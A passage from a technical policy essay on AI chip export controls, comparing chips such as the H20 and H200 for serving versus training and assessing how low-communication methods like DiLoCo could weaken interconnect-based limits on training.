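Below that level, a developer needs ways to send less data or spend less time waiting for it, and V3's gains from such methods were modest. The four-server rule cut network traffic by at most half, and 8-bit numbers cut the remainder by a quarter. Overlapping communication with equally long computation can at best halve the total time. Together, these methods give at most about a fivefold gain.

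That falls far short of a thousandfold cut, as V4's rule shows. At 50 GB/s, the speed of one of V3's network cards, a chip can hide the communication for 307 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the figure is 154 trillion, which is still usable. At a thousandth of 50 GB/s, or 50 megabytes per second, it is 0.3 trillion, which is 0.03 per cent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed.

A developer under such a limit would keep each layer's experts within one pod. If a regulator allowed pods of 128 chips, the size Scher and Thiergart describe, each of V3's 16 pipeline stages would fit in one pod, since each occupied 128 chips. With an ordinary one-way pipeline, only the activations between stages and their gradients would cross the slow links. A V3 training step covered 63 million tokens, so a pod in the middle of the pipeline would send about 1.8 TB per step. That takes 0.3 seconds at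 full network speed and 0.6 at half speed, and either could easily overlap with computation in a 20-second step. At a thousandth of full speed it takes 280 seconds, and pretraining would last about two years instead of 54 days. One pod working alone would need 2.4 years, if it had enough memory, so connecting the other fifteen would shorten training very little.

The developer could instead give each pod a full copy of the model, again if memory allowed. Each exchange of gradients would then take at least 210 seconds. Methods such as DiLoCo make these exchanges less frequent, but V3's design is not evidence of how well they work at this scale. The V3 run also didn't test a limit between pods, because its heaviest traffic went between servers, over a network whose speed was not restricted.

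The way DeepSeek served V3 also raises a problem for the regulator. Its smallest unit for decode was 320 H800s in 40 servers, with one expert on each chip and constant traffic among the chips, so a limit of 128 chips per pod would have forced a redesign. But a pod of 320 H800s has 25.6 TB of memory, more than twice V3's full training state at 16 bytes per parameter. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, it could have pretrained V3 in less than a year without exchanging data with another pod. A model needing ten times as much arithmetic would have taken more than nine years.

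## The H20 and chips built for serving

After BIS dropped its bandwidth condition in October 2023, the rule limited only arithmetic speed, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the design of the H800. It kept the H100's links and had larger, faster memory, but lost most of the H100's arithmetic speed. That made it close to a serving chip, though nobody had intended the rule to permit serving. Nvidia sold the H20 in very large numbers.

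### How the H20 compares with the H100

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Links to other chips, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Operations per byte of memory bandwidth | 37 | 295 |

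Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 thresholds. Its TPP is about 1 per cent under 2,400, the level at which exporters had to notify BIS. A performance density of 3.2 would also have required a notice, but the H20's silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9. Exporters could therefore ship it without a licence or a notice. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing policy, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia had pushed memory bandwidth as high as it could because the rule did not limit it.

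### Decode and training on the H20

For a single user, decode speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth. Two H20s can fetch the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model in 17.5 milliseconds, while two H100s take 21. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress arguing against the sales, puts the H20 at 20 per cent faster than the H100 for inference, which matches its advantage in memory bandwidth.

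That figure does not hold for every kind of serving, because the H20 is strong at decode with small and medium batches but mediocre at the rest. After loading the weights, two H20s have room for about 40 conversations of 4,000 tokens, while two H100s have room for about 15. At the chips' rated speeds, the H20 pair could generate over two and a half times as many tokens per second in total. In servers of eight chips, memory is less scarce, so operators can run hundreds of conversations at once. The H20s then reach their arithmetic limit at about 8,500 tokens per second, roughly half of what eight H100s could produce. The H20 does even worse at prefill. Two H20s take about 1.9 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, while two H100s take 0.3 seconds.

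Training slows in proportion to the lost arithmetic performance. It takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100, so a developer would need about 107,000 H20s to replace the 16,000 H100s in the earlier estimate for Llama 3. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress described pending Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s at a total of $16 billion, or about $12,000 each. At that price, matching the arithmetic performance of one H100 would cost about $82,000, well above the price of an H100.

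The H20's links do not add to this penalty. In the eight-chip training example used for the H800, the exchanges between chips take 83 milliseconds on H20s, as they do on H100s, but the arithmetic takes 2.9 seconds, so communication inside the server hardly matters. Training on H20s is difficult because it costs more and requires connecting and powering several times as many chips.

Tencent may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model released in November 2024, according to the Institute for Progress, which cites the company's own reports. The model uses 52 billion parameters per token and was trained on 7 trillion tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, two-thirds of DeepSeek-V3's total. The institute calculates that training would have taken at least four months if Tencent had stayed below the US threshold for a "supercomputer", which it puts at about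 2,700 H20s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 2,700 chips would take a little over five months. A large company could therefore train a model of V3's class on chips marketed for inference, given enough time or a larger cluster.

### The dispute over selling serving chips

Opponents of H20 sales mostly accepted that the chip was poor at training. They mainly argued that inference had become part of making a frontier model. Developers use it to generate synthetic training data and the rollouts for reinforcement learning, and newer models give better answers when they use more computation on each one. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise argued that US controls focused on training hardware and neglected inference, which was becoming a main driver of progress.

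The order of 1.3 million H20s was equivalent to about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput and about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. It could therefore look modest or enormous, depending on which resource one expected to be scarce.

On the other side, Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sought to recover a strategic argument for exporting inference capacity, while conceding that most reasonable observers seemed to oppose such exports. Another argument for sales is that China would otherwise buy its own chips. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, held in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the American ban had been achieving what China wanted. The news explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reported that Chinese chips could already match the H20.

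Whether Huawei's Ascend 910C matches the H20 depends on the workload. Its TPP is 12,032, about five times the H20's, but its memory bandwidth is 3.2 TB/s, a fifth lower. On paper, this makes it much better for training but somewhat worse for decode with few users. The Institute for Progress answered the substitution argument with production figures, estimating that Huawei had parts for only about one million 910Cs, and that many of those parts were bought through shell companies or stockpiled before controls took effect. If Chinese factories can't meet demand, imported H20s add to China's total supply of AI chips and displace few domestic ones.

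The production argument is persuasive for 2025, but it concerns how much computing power China has, not whether a chip can permit serving while preventing training. The two camps were often arguing about different aims. Someone who wanted only to prevent frontier training could accept limited H20 sales, because the chip makes training several times more expensive, but someone worried about rollouts or military use of existing models could not.

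### Memory enters the rules

BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The control covered memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, including the kinds used in AI chips. It applied to memory sold on its own but not to memory already packaged with a processor, so Huawei could no longer legally buy the memory separately, even though every H20 contained it. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and according to the Institute for Progress, Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply.

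The Institute for Progress proposed that BIS close the gap either by restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS already controlled separately, or by adding memory bandwidth to the criteria that define a controlled chip. The government did something like the second almost immediately, but by letter to one company. Nvidia disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the government had told it to obtain a licence before exporting the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer.

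That test does not include arithmetic speed, so a chip too slow to train anything would still need a licence if its memory were as fast as the H20's. The letter therefore made the ability to serve models a reason for control. The licence requirement led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip (Nvidia, 2025).

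The policy lasted about three months. In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). By December, the US government had approved only limited quantities and Chinese regulators had banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

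### The H200 and the January 2026 ceilings

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so it lacks the H20's weakness in training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. ITIF defended the sales, arguing that China would get good American chips but not the best ones, since Nvidia had moved on to its Blackwell generation.

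The Institute for Progress thought the gap between good chips and the best ones was small for training. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H100 and H200's generation. The institute estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 per cent more. Using chips a generation behind therefore raises the cost of a training run, as the H20's reduced arithmetic performance does, but by far less.

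The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation on 15 January. BIS had presumed it would deny licences for such chips, but would now consider them case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, only just qualifies, at 20,800 and 6,000 GB/s according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. A chip that reaches either limit still faces a presumption of denial, whereas the 2022 control applied only to chips that reached both of its limits.

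The definitions are more careful than those of 2022. Memory bandwidth counts traffic to all of a chip's dynamic memory (DRAM), inside or outside the package, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. This prevents a designer from hiding fast memory by attaching it through a link. Interconnect bandwidth is again a two-way total, excluding links to other chips in the same package. Exporters must declare the interconnect bandwidth and a laboratory must confirm it, but the rule sets no maximum.

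The rule also isn't designed to prevent training. A Chinese buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to give undisclosed customers model weights trained on them, which makes sense only if BIS expects customers to train models. The buyer must also keep out military users and screen anyone with remote access.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample that it selects from each shipment. These tests can confirm a chip's speed, memory and links, but not what the buyer will run on it. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo based partly on discussions with export-control specialists, Tang and Tran (2026) warn that the remaining conditions are hard to audit once the chips are in China, where owners can move them and shell companies can obscure who uses them.

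Another condition disadvantages purpose-built serving chips. The total processing power of a product exported to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped of that product to American customers. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A future chip designed solely for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. The easier route is therefore available to general-purpose chips that train well, but not to a new export model that trains badly.

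The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) used the 50 per cent condition to estimate that China could buy at most 850,000 H200s. It assumed that Nvidia had sold two million, 85 per cent of them to American customers.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Reuters reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

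Far fewer arrived, because Beijing also had to approve imports. In July a US commerce official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China then let some deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case licences. In August, James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*) wrote that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

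On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. So at the start of December 2026 exporters could still use the January rule, but little trade was taking place under it.

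By then the US government had turned to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A rule of 16 November added controls on overseas data centres and required new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). So the American rule most plainly aimed at preventing training relies on identifying customers rather than on requiring a different kind of chip.

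### Accelerators sold for serving

Chipmakers have begun to separate serving from training for commercial reasons. The figures below come from the makers, except for the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's prefill chip, the Rubin CPX, which is reportedly about 2 TB/s. Not all makers count link traffic the same way.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links per chip | Number formats | Marketed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
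| Nvidia Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 2.5 TB/s | 8-bit and above | Decode |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 4-bit and above | Inference |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 4-bit and above | Prefill and recommendation |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 4-bit and above | Decode and training |
| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 GB | about 2 TB/s | No NVLink | 4-bit and above | Prefill |

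Groq's design is the most specialised of these. Groq was a start-up that sold its chips only for inference. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced a new version the following March. The chip holds the model in static memory (SRAM) on the processor and has no high-bandwidth memory. SRAM is extremely fast, but each chip has so little of it that an operator has to spread a model over many chips. Storing the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits each takes 140 chips, and conversations need additional memory.

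Its full training state of 1,120 GB would need 2,240 chips, or about nine of Nvidia's 256-chip racks, and activations would add more. Buying that many chips for their memory would be wildly impractical, but each is also rated at about 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the nine racks could do the arithmetic for Llama 3's training run in roughly ten weeks, if someone wrote the software and 8-bit training worked on this hardware. Groq's design also shows a gap in the January 2026 rule. The ceiling on memory bandwidth covers only DRAM, so 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth doesn't count towards it.

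Google's eighth generation of accelerators, announced in April 2026, consists of the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8i has about 80 per cent of the 8t's peak arithmetic speed and a third more memory, so a single 8i would be a capable training chip. Google said both can run a range of workloads and that specialising makes each more efficient. The two differ more in how many chips Google joins together, up to 9,600 for the 8t and 1,152 for the 8i.

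Decode and training can both benefit from fast memory, though they are usually treated as opposites. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same arithmetic speed and links but different memory. Huawei assigned the 950DT, which has the faster memory, to both decode and training, and the cheaper 950PR to prefill. Training resembles prefill in its arithmetic, as Ma and Patterson noted, but it has a much larger state to hold and move, so it also benefits from good memory. A regulator who treated fast memory as the sign of a serving chip would therefore approve the 950DT, the chip Huawei intends for training.

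The Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025, has the opposite balance to the H20. It has high arithmetic throughput and uses inexpensive graphics memory, since memory rarely limits the speed of prefill. It lacks NVLink, so it is badly suited to tensor parallelism. A developer could still train with data or pipeline parallelism over ordinary network cards, and a prefill chip would be considerably more useful for this than an H20.

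### What would stop a chip from training

Most differences between serving and training chips affect only cost and speed, because the two tasks use the same basic operation. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its inputs *X* by its weights *W* to give *Y* = *XW*. In the backward pass, the layer receives *G*, the gradient of the error with respect to *Y*. It computes *X*ᵀ*G* to find how its weights should change, and *GW*ᵀ to pass the gradient back to the layer before. All three are matrix multiplications, so a chip that can multiply any two matrices can do most of the computation in training.

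Amazon's chips show how little may separate an inference product from a training product. Its Inferentia2 chip, sold for inference, has the same type of core as the first Trainium, sold for training. Each has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory and performs about 190 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The servers differ more. The largest Inferentia2 server has 12 chips and a 100 Gb/s network connection, while a 16-chip Trainium server has 800 Gb/s. The core does not prevent a customer from fine-tuning a small model on Inferentia2, but the network is inadequate for a large training run. Hunyuan-Large remains the more important example because of its size.

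Training on chips with less computing power, such as the H20, takes more chips or more time. Training on chips with too little memory, such as Groq's, requires splitting the training state across more of them. If a maker withholds training software, a determined buyer can write it, as DeepSeek did for the H800. Each of these obstacles deters a small company more than a state.

Number formats can be a stronger barrier to training. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, multiplied 8-bit integers and was used only for inference. Gradients range from very large to very small, and integers with one fixed scale lose the small ones. Google added floating-point arithmetic to the next generation so that it could train models. But the barrier is weaker now, since DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for training V3 in an 8-bit floating-point format. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress knew of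 no frontier company training at scale with 4-bit arithmetic, though it expected some to try in 2026. A rule that allowed only integer formats would also ban nearly every serving chip now on sale.

Memory that nobody can rewrite comes closest to making training impossible. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas introduced a chip with the weights of one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, built permanently into its circuits. The owner can't change those weights, and so can't train the model or load a different one. The chip also has some rewritable memory for small add-on sets of weights, which customers can train elsewhere and use to adjust the model's behaviour. An operator who wanted a newer model would have to buy new chips, which would be expensive for a company that replaces its models every few months.

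## DiLoCo and other ways to train over slow links

Interconnect limits rely on the assumption that copies of a model have to exchange gradients at every training step. Since 2023, researchers have published methods that avoid this. The best known is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), from Google DeepMind, which lets each copy train alone for many steps between exchanges. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, describes two groups who want such methods: large companies training across several sites, and communities pooling their computers over the internet. An operator whose pods are connected only by slow links could also use these methods.

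### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose *M* groups of chips each hold a full copy of a model, all with the same weights *θ*. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps, using an ordinary optimiser and the fast links inside the group. Group *m* ends up with weights *θₘ* and calculates its total change:

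Δₘ = *θ* − *θₘ*

The groups average these changes to get Δ. A second program, the outer optimiser, uses Δ in place of a gradient to update the old shared weights. Every group copies the new weights and starts again.

The outer optimiser also keeps a running total *v* of past changes, so the weights tend to continue in the direction they have been moving. In a common form, it computes *v* ← *μv* + Δ and then *θ* ← *θ* − *η*(Δ + *μv*), where *μ* is usually 0.9 and *η* sets the size of the update. Setting *μ* = 0 and *η* = 1 just averages the copies, which worked poorly in the 2023 experiments.

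Copies of a model diverge when they train separately, so averaging their changes gives a worse update than a gradient computed jointly. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of the reduced traffic, and it grows with *H*, the number of steps between exchanges. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues tested a model with 150 million parameters, exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut traffic twentyfold but raised perplexity by 2.9 per cent. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

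### The bandwidth DiLoCo needs

A group's average bandwidth is the size of its update divided by the time between exchanges:

bandwidth = (parameters × bits per parameter) / (*H* × seconds per step)

An update for Llama 3.1 405B is 6.48 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) assumes 26 seconds per step for this model. A group that sends an update every 100 local steps, or 2,600 seconds, therefore averages about 2.5 Gb/s in total, compared with 249 Gb/s if it sent one at every step. When many groups average their updates by the standard ring method, each sends nearly twice the size of an update, which nearly doubles both rates.

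An average bandwidth figure can mislead if the groups stop work during the exchange, because at 2.5 Gb/s they would spend as long communicating as computing. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips busy 95 per cent of the time required 33.9 Gb/s with 100 local steps, compared with 323.8 Gb/s for conventional training.

By the same formula, the thousandfold cut considered earlier for DeepSeek-V3 would slow training only modestly with DiLoCo, though it looks severe for ordinary data parallelism. With 16 pods of 128 chips, each pod holding a full copy of the model, one exchange of 16-bit updates would take at least 210 seconds, or about 390 by the ring method. If the pods exchanged updates every hundred steps, or every 2,000 seconds at V3's 20 seconds per step, the exchanges would lengthen the run by 10 to 20 per cent. This assumes that each pod has enough memory and that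 training the copies separately does not harm the model much.

### Smaller and smoother exchanges

The original DiLoCo sends nothing for a long time and then sends the whole update at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers and sends them at different times. For a 24-layer model, this reduced peak bandwidth eightfold without changing the total traffic. The method also lets the groups keep training while a fragment is in transit, and cuts each number in the update to 4 bits.

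They tested the combination by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of text. The two groups exchanged 1.10 TB, compared with 441 TB in conventional training, and reached a loss (the model's error in predicting unseen text) of 2.66, essentially the same as the 2.67 from conventional training. They estimated that the run would take 0.88 hours over a 1 Gb/s link, instead of 109 hours. Overlapping makes each update arrive slightly out of date, but in a smaller test a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent.

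Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed updates much further in *Covenant-72B*, using a method called SparseLoCo. A group sends only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That comes to 896 bits per block, or 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues had found that dropping most of an update worked significantly worse than rounding its numbers. SparseLoCo compensates by storing what it leaves out and adding most of it to the next update, a technique called error feedback. This requires storing an extra number for every parameter. The groups also choose different positions to send, so each has to download every other group's update, and the amount it downloads grows with the number of groups.

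Two methods from 2026 mainly reduce waiting time. In Douillard, Rush and colleagues' *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. A broken group does not stop the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, 88 per cent of computing time was useful with eight groups, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could drop failed chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) keeps the copies close rather than identical. The chips spend more of their time computing, and the results are comparable to DiLoCo's or closely match them.

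### The memory obstacle

DiLoCo and these variants require each group to hold the model's whole training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, eight H100s have room for at most 40 billion parameters, before counting activations. Llama 3.1 405B would need at least 81 H100s in every group.

The outer optimiser also stores the old shared weights and its running total, which take another 8 bytes per parameter at 32-bit precision. These are easier to manage because a server's ordinary memory can hold them between exchanges. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 100 billion parameters, streaming fragments in and out would add only 20 GB to the 1,117 GB that the weights and the ordinary optimiser occupy on the accelerators.

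Memory is a serious obstacle for a single server but a weak one for a large pod. At 16 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's training state takes 10.7 TB, slightly more than the 10.2 TB available on 128 H800s. With the 16-bit optimiser averages that DeepSeek used, the state shrinks to about 8 TB and fits on those chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had proposed registering clusters above a certain computing power and has since added a memory threshold, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

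### Splitting one model across slow links

Pipeline parallelism avoids the memory obstacle by giving each group only some of the layers. SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, does this with unreliable machines on slow connections and shifts work when a machine drops out. Other researchers have put different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different machines.

Pipelines suit large models because computation grows faster than traffic. For each token, a stage with *L* layers of width *d* performs about 12*Ld*² multiplications in the forward pass but sends only *d* numbers to the next stage, or *d*/*c* if it compresses them by a factor of *c*. The ratio of multiplications to numbers sent is therefore about 12*Ldc*. Doubling the width quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the traffic, so the network has twice as long to send each number.

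Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Volunteers contributed 330 machines over 40 days, most with consumer graphics cards, and the company Pluralis Research ran a few of its own. The model was divided into seven stages, with many machines working on each, and no volunteer held all of it. The system restricted the activations passing between stages so that about 51 numbers, instead of 5,120, could represent each token. Machines working on the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background.

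The run achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised H100 cluster, measured in tokens per unit of computing power, and its final loss was close to that of a centralised run. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would need less bandwidth for the same amount of computation, which follows from the ratio above. But they hold each participant's speed constant as models grow. A pod of 128 accelerators finishes its share of the work far faster than a home computer, so it needs correspondingly faster links.

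Compression on this scale would still make a large difference to a pod. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, sending activations between stages at a thousandth of normal speed took 280 seconds per step. A hundredfold compression would reduce that to 2.8 seconds, which would fit inside a 20-second step. It is an open question whether a model of V3's size would learn as well with its activations compressed this much, since Pluralis-8B is nearly eighty times smaller.

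### The record so far

In DiLoCo's main 2023 experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. They reached a perplexity of 15.02, better than the 15.30 of a conventional run with the same computation and data. A conventional run that spread the same computation over eight times as many updates reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times the total computation and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

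*OpenDiLoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment at the same size and also trained across three countries. Its eight copies caught up with the stronger conventional run only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas those in the original experiment had caught up at around 64,000.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect scaled the method up to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. There was no matching centralized run to compare it with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Lidin and colleagues measured 32.7 per cent for INTELLECT-1 and 41.7 per cent for Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained centrally with about 40 per cent more computation.

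The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are larger, and several include a direct comparison:

| Experiment | Parameters | Groups | Links between groups | Result against a normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 2 | Simulated | Loss 2.66 against 2.67 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 7 stages, many machines each | At least 200 Mb/s | Loss slightly worse |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | Up to 9 billion | 8 | Data-centre network | Similar benchmark scores |
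| DiLoCo scaling study (2025) | 10 billion | 2 | Simulated | Loss 0.19% lower |
| DiLoCo scaling study (2025) | 10 billion | 4 | Simulated | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 Mb/s down, 110 Mb/s up | No matching run |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) described the four-region run. In its one direct comparison, Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 per cent accuracy on benchmarks with the new method and 64.4 per cent without it. In simulations of eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s.

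Covenant-72B is the most important of these runs for judging an interconnect limit because of its size. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described it as the largest run of its kind. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, enough to hold the training state. They trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, between exchanges and processed 1.1 trillion tokens in all.

They reported that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. Uploading an update of about 2 GB takes 145 seconds at 110 Mb/s, and downloading 19 others takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. Some links were probably faster than stated. Even with ten-minute exchanges, the chips would have been computing two-thirds of the time.

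The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B's 65.6. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6 per cent, below Llama 2's 84.3. Llama 2 was trained with about 75 per cent more computation, but it dates from 2023 and used different data. The comparison therefore shows that the method can produce a competent 72-billion-parameter model, but gives little evidence of how much the slow links reduced its quality. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience 40B, another model trained over the internet, while its training was still in progress. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

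Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total and about an eightieth of Llama 3.1 405B's.

### Scaling laws that point in different directions

To predict results at larger sizes, Charles and colleagues trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight groups. The increase in loss over conventional training grew with the number of groups and shrank with model size. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher for the smallest model and 1.1 per cent higher for the largest.

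DiLoCo with a single group outperformed conventional training at every model size, because the outer optimiser helps even when there is nothing to synchronise. Comparing multi-group DiLoCo with conventional training therefore understates the harm from splitting the work. Splitting the training of the largest of these models among eight groups raised the loss by 1.5 per cent relative to single-group DiLoCo.

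They then fitted the results in two ways. One formula covers all the runs, with *N* parameters and *M* groups:

loss ≈ 19.226 × *N*^(−0.0985) × *M*^(0.0116)

Here the percentage penalty for adding groups is the same at every model size. To cancel it, a developer has to enlarge the model by a factor of *M*^0.118, where *M* is the number of groups. The experiments used 20 tokens per parameter, so computation grows with the square of model size and rises by a factor of *M*^0.236, which is 1.6 for 8 groups and nearly 9 for 10,000.

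The other approach fits a separate curve for each number of groups. The curves for more groups fall faster, so they eventually cross the others. By this extrapolation, eight groups would match conventional training at about 10 billion parameters and beat it beyond that, so there would be no penalty for a frontier model.

The results of the largest runs with four groups fall between the two predictions. At 10 billion parameters, the separate curves predict a loss about 0.3 per cent below conventional training, but the actual loss was 0.29 per cent above it. The joint formula predicts that four groups would do 1.6 per cent worse than one, but they did only 0.5 per cent worse. Charles and colleagues had not tuned the settings for these runs individually, which may explain part of the difference. Data on at most eight groups and 10 billion parameters are not enough to determine what would happen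 with hundreds of groups and a much larger model.

### The dispute over frontier training

In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet was technically feasible. Without compression, rarer exchanges or overlap, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over typical 60 Mb/s upload links would take about 5,000 years. With all three, Sevilla did not expect bandwidth to be the binding constraint any time soon. Sevilla interpreted the scaling results slightly more favourably than the joint formula implies, and put the penalty at 1.5 times the computation for 8 groups and, "naively", 6 times for 10,000.

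Sevilla still thought projects that train over the internet were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as Grok 4. The computation used by these projects had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

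Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considered a well-funded developer instead of a network of volunteers. Rahman's simulator, built at MIRI, multiplies several efficiency factors to estimate overall efficiency. Taking more steps between exchanges lowers efficiency by 2 to 10 per cent, and compressing updates 150-fold, the simulator's default, is assumed to lower it by about 1 per cent. Averaging many copies lowers it far more. With 625 groups doing the equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B's training, overall efficiency falls to 0.15, so the run needs 6.6 times as much computation as a central one. Sevilla's rough rule gives a similar penalty only at 10,000 groups.

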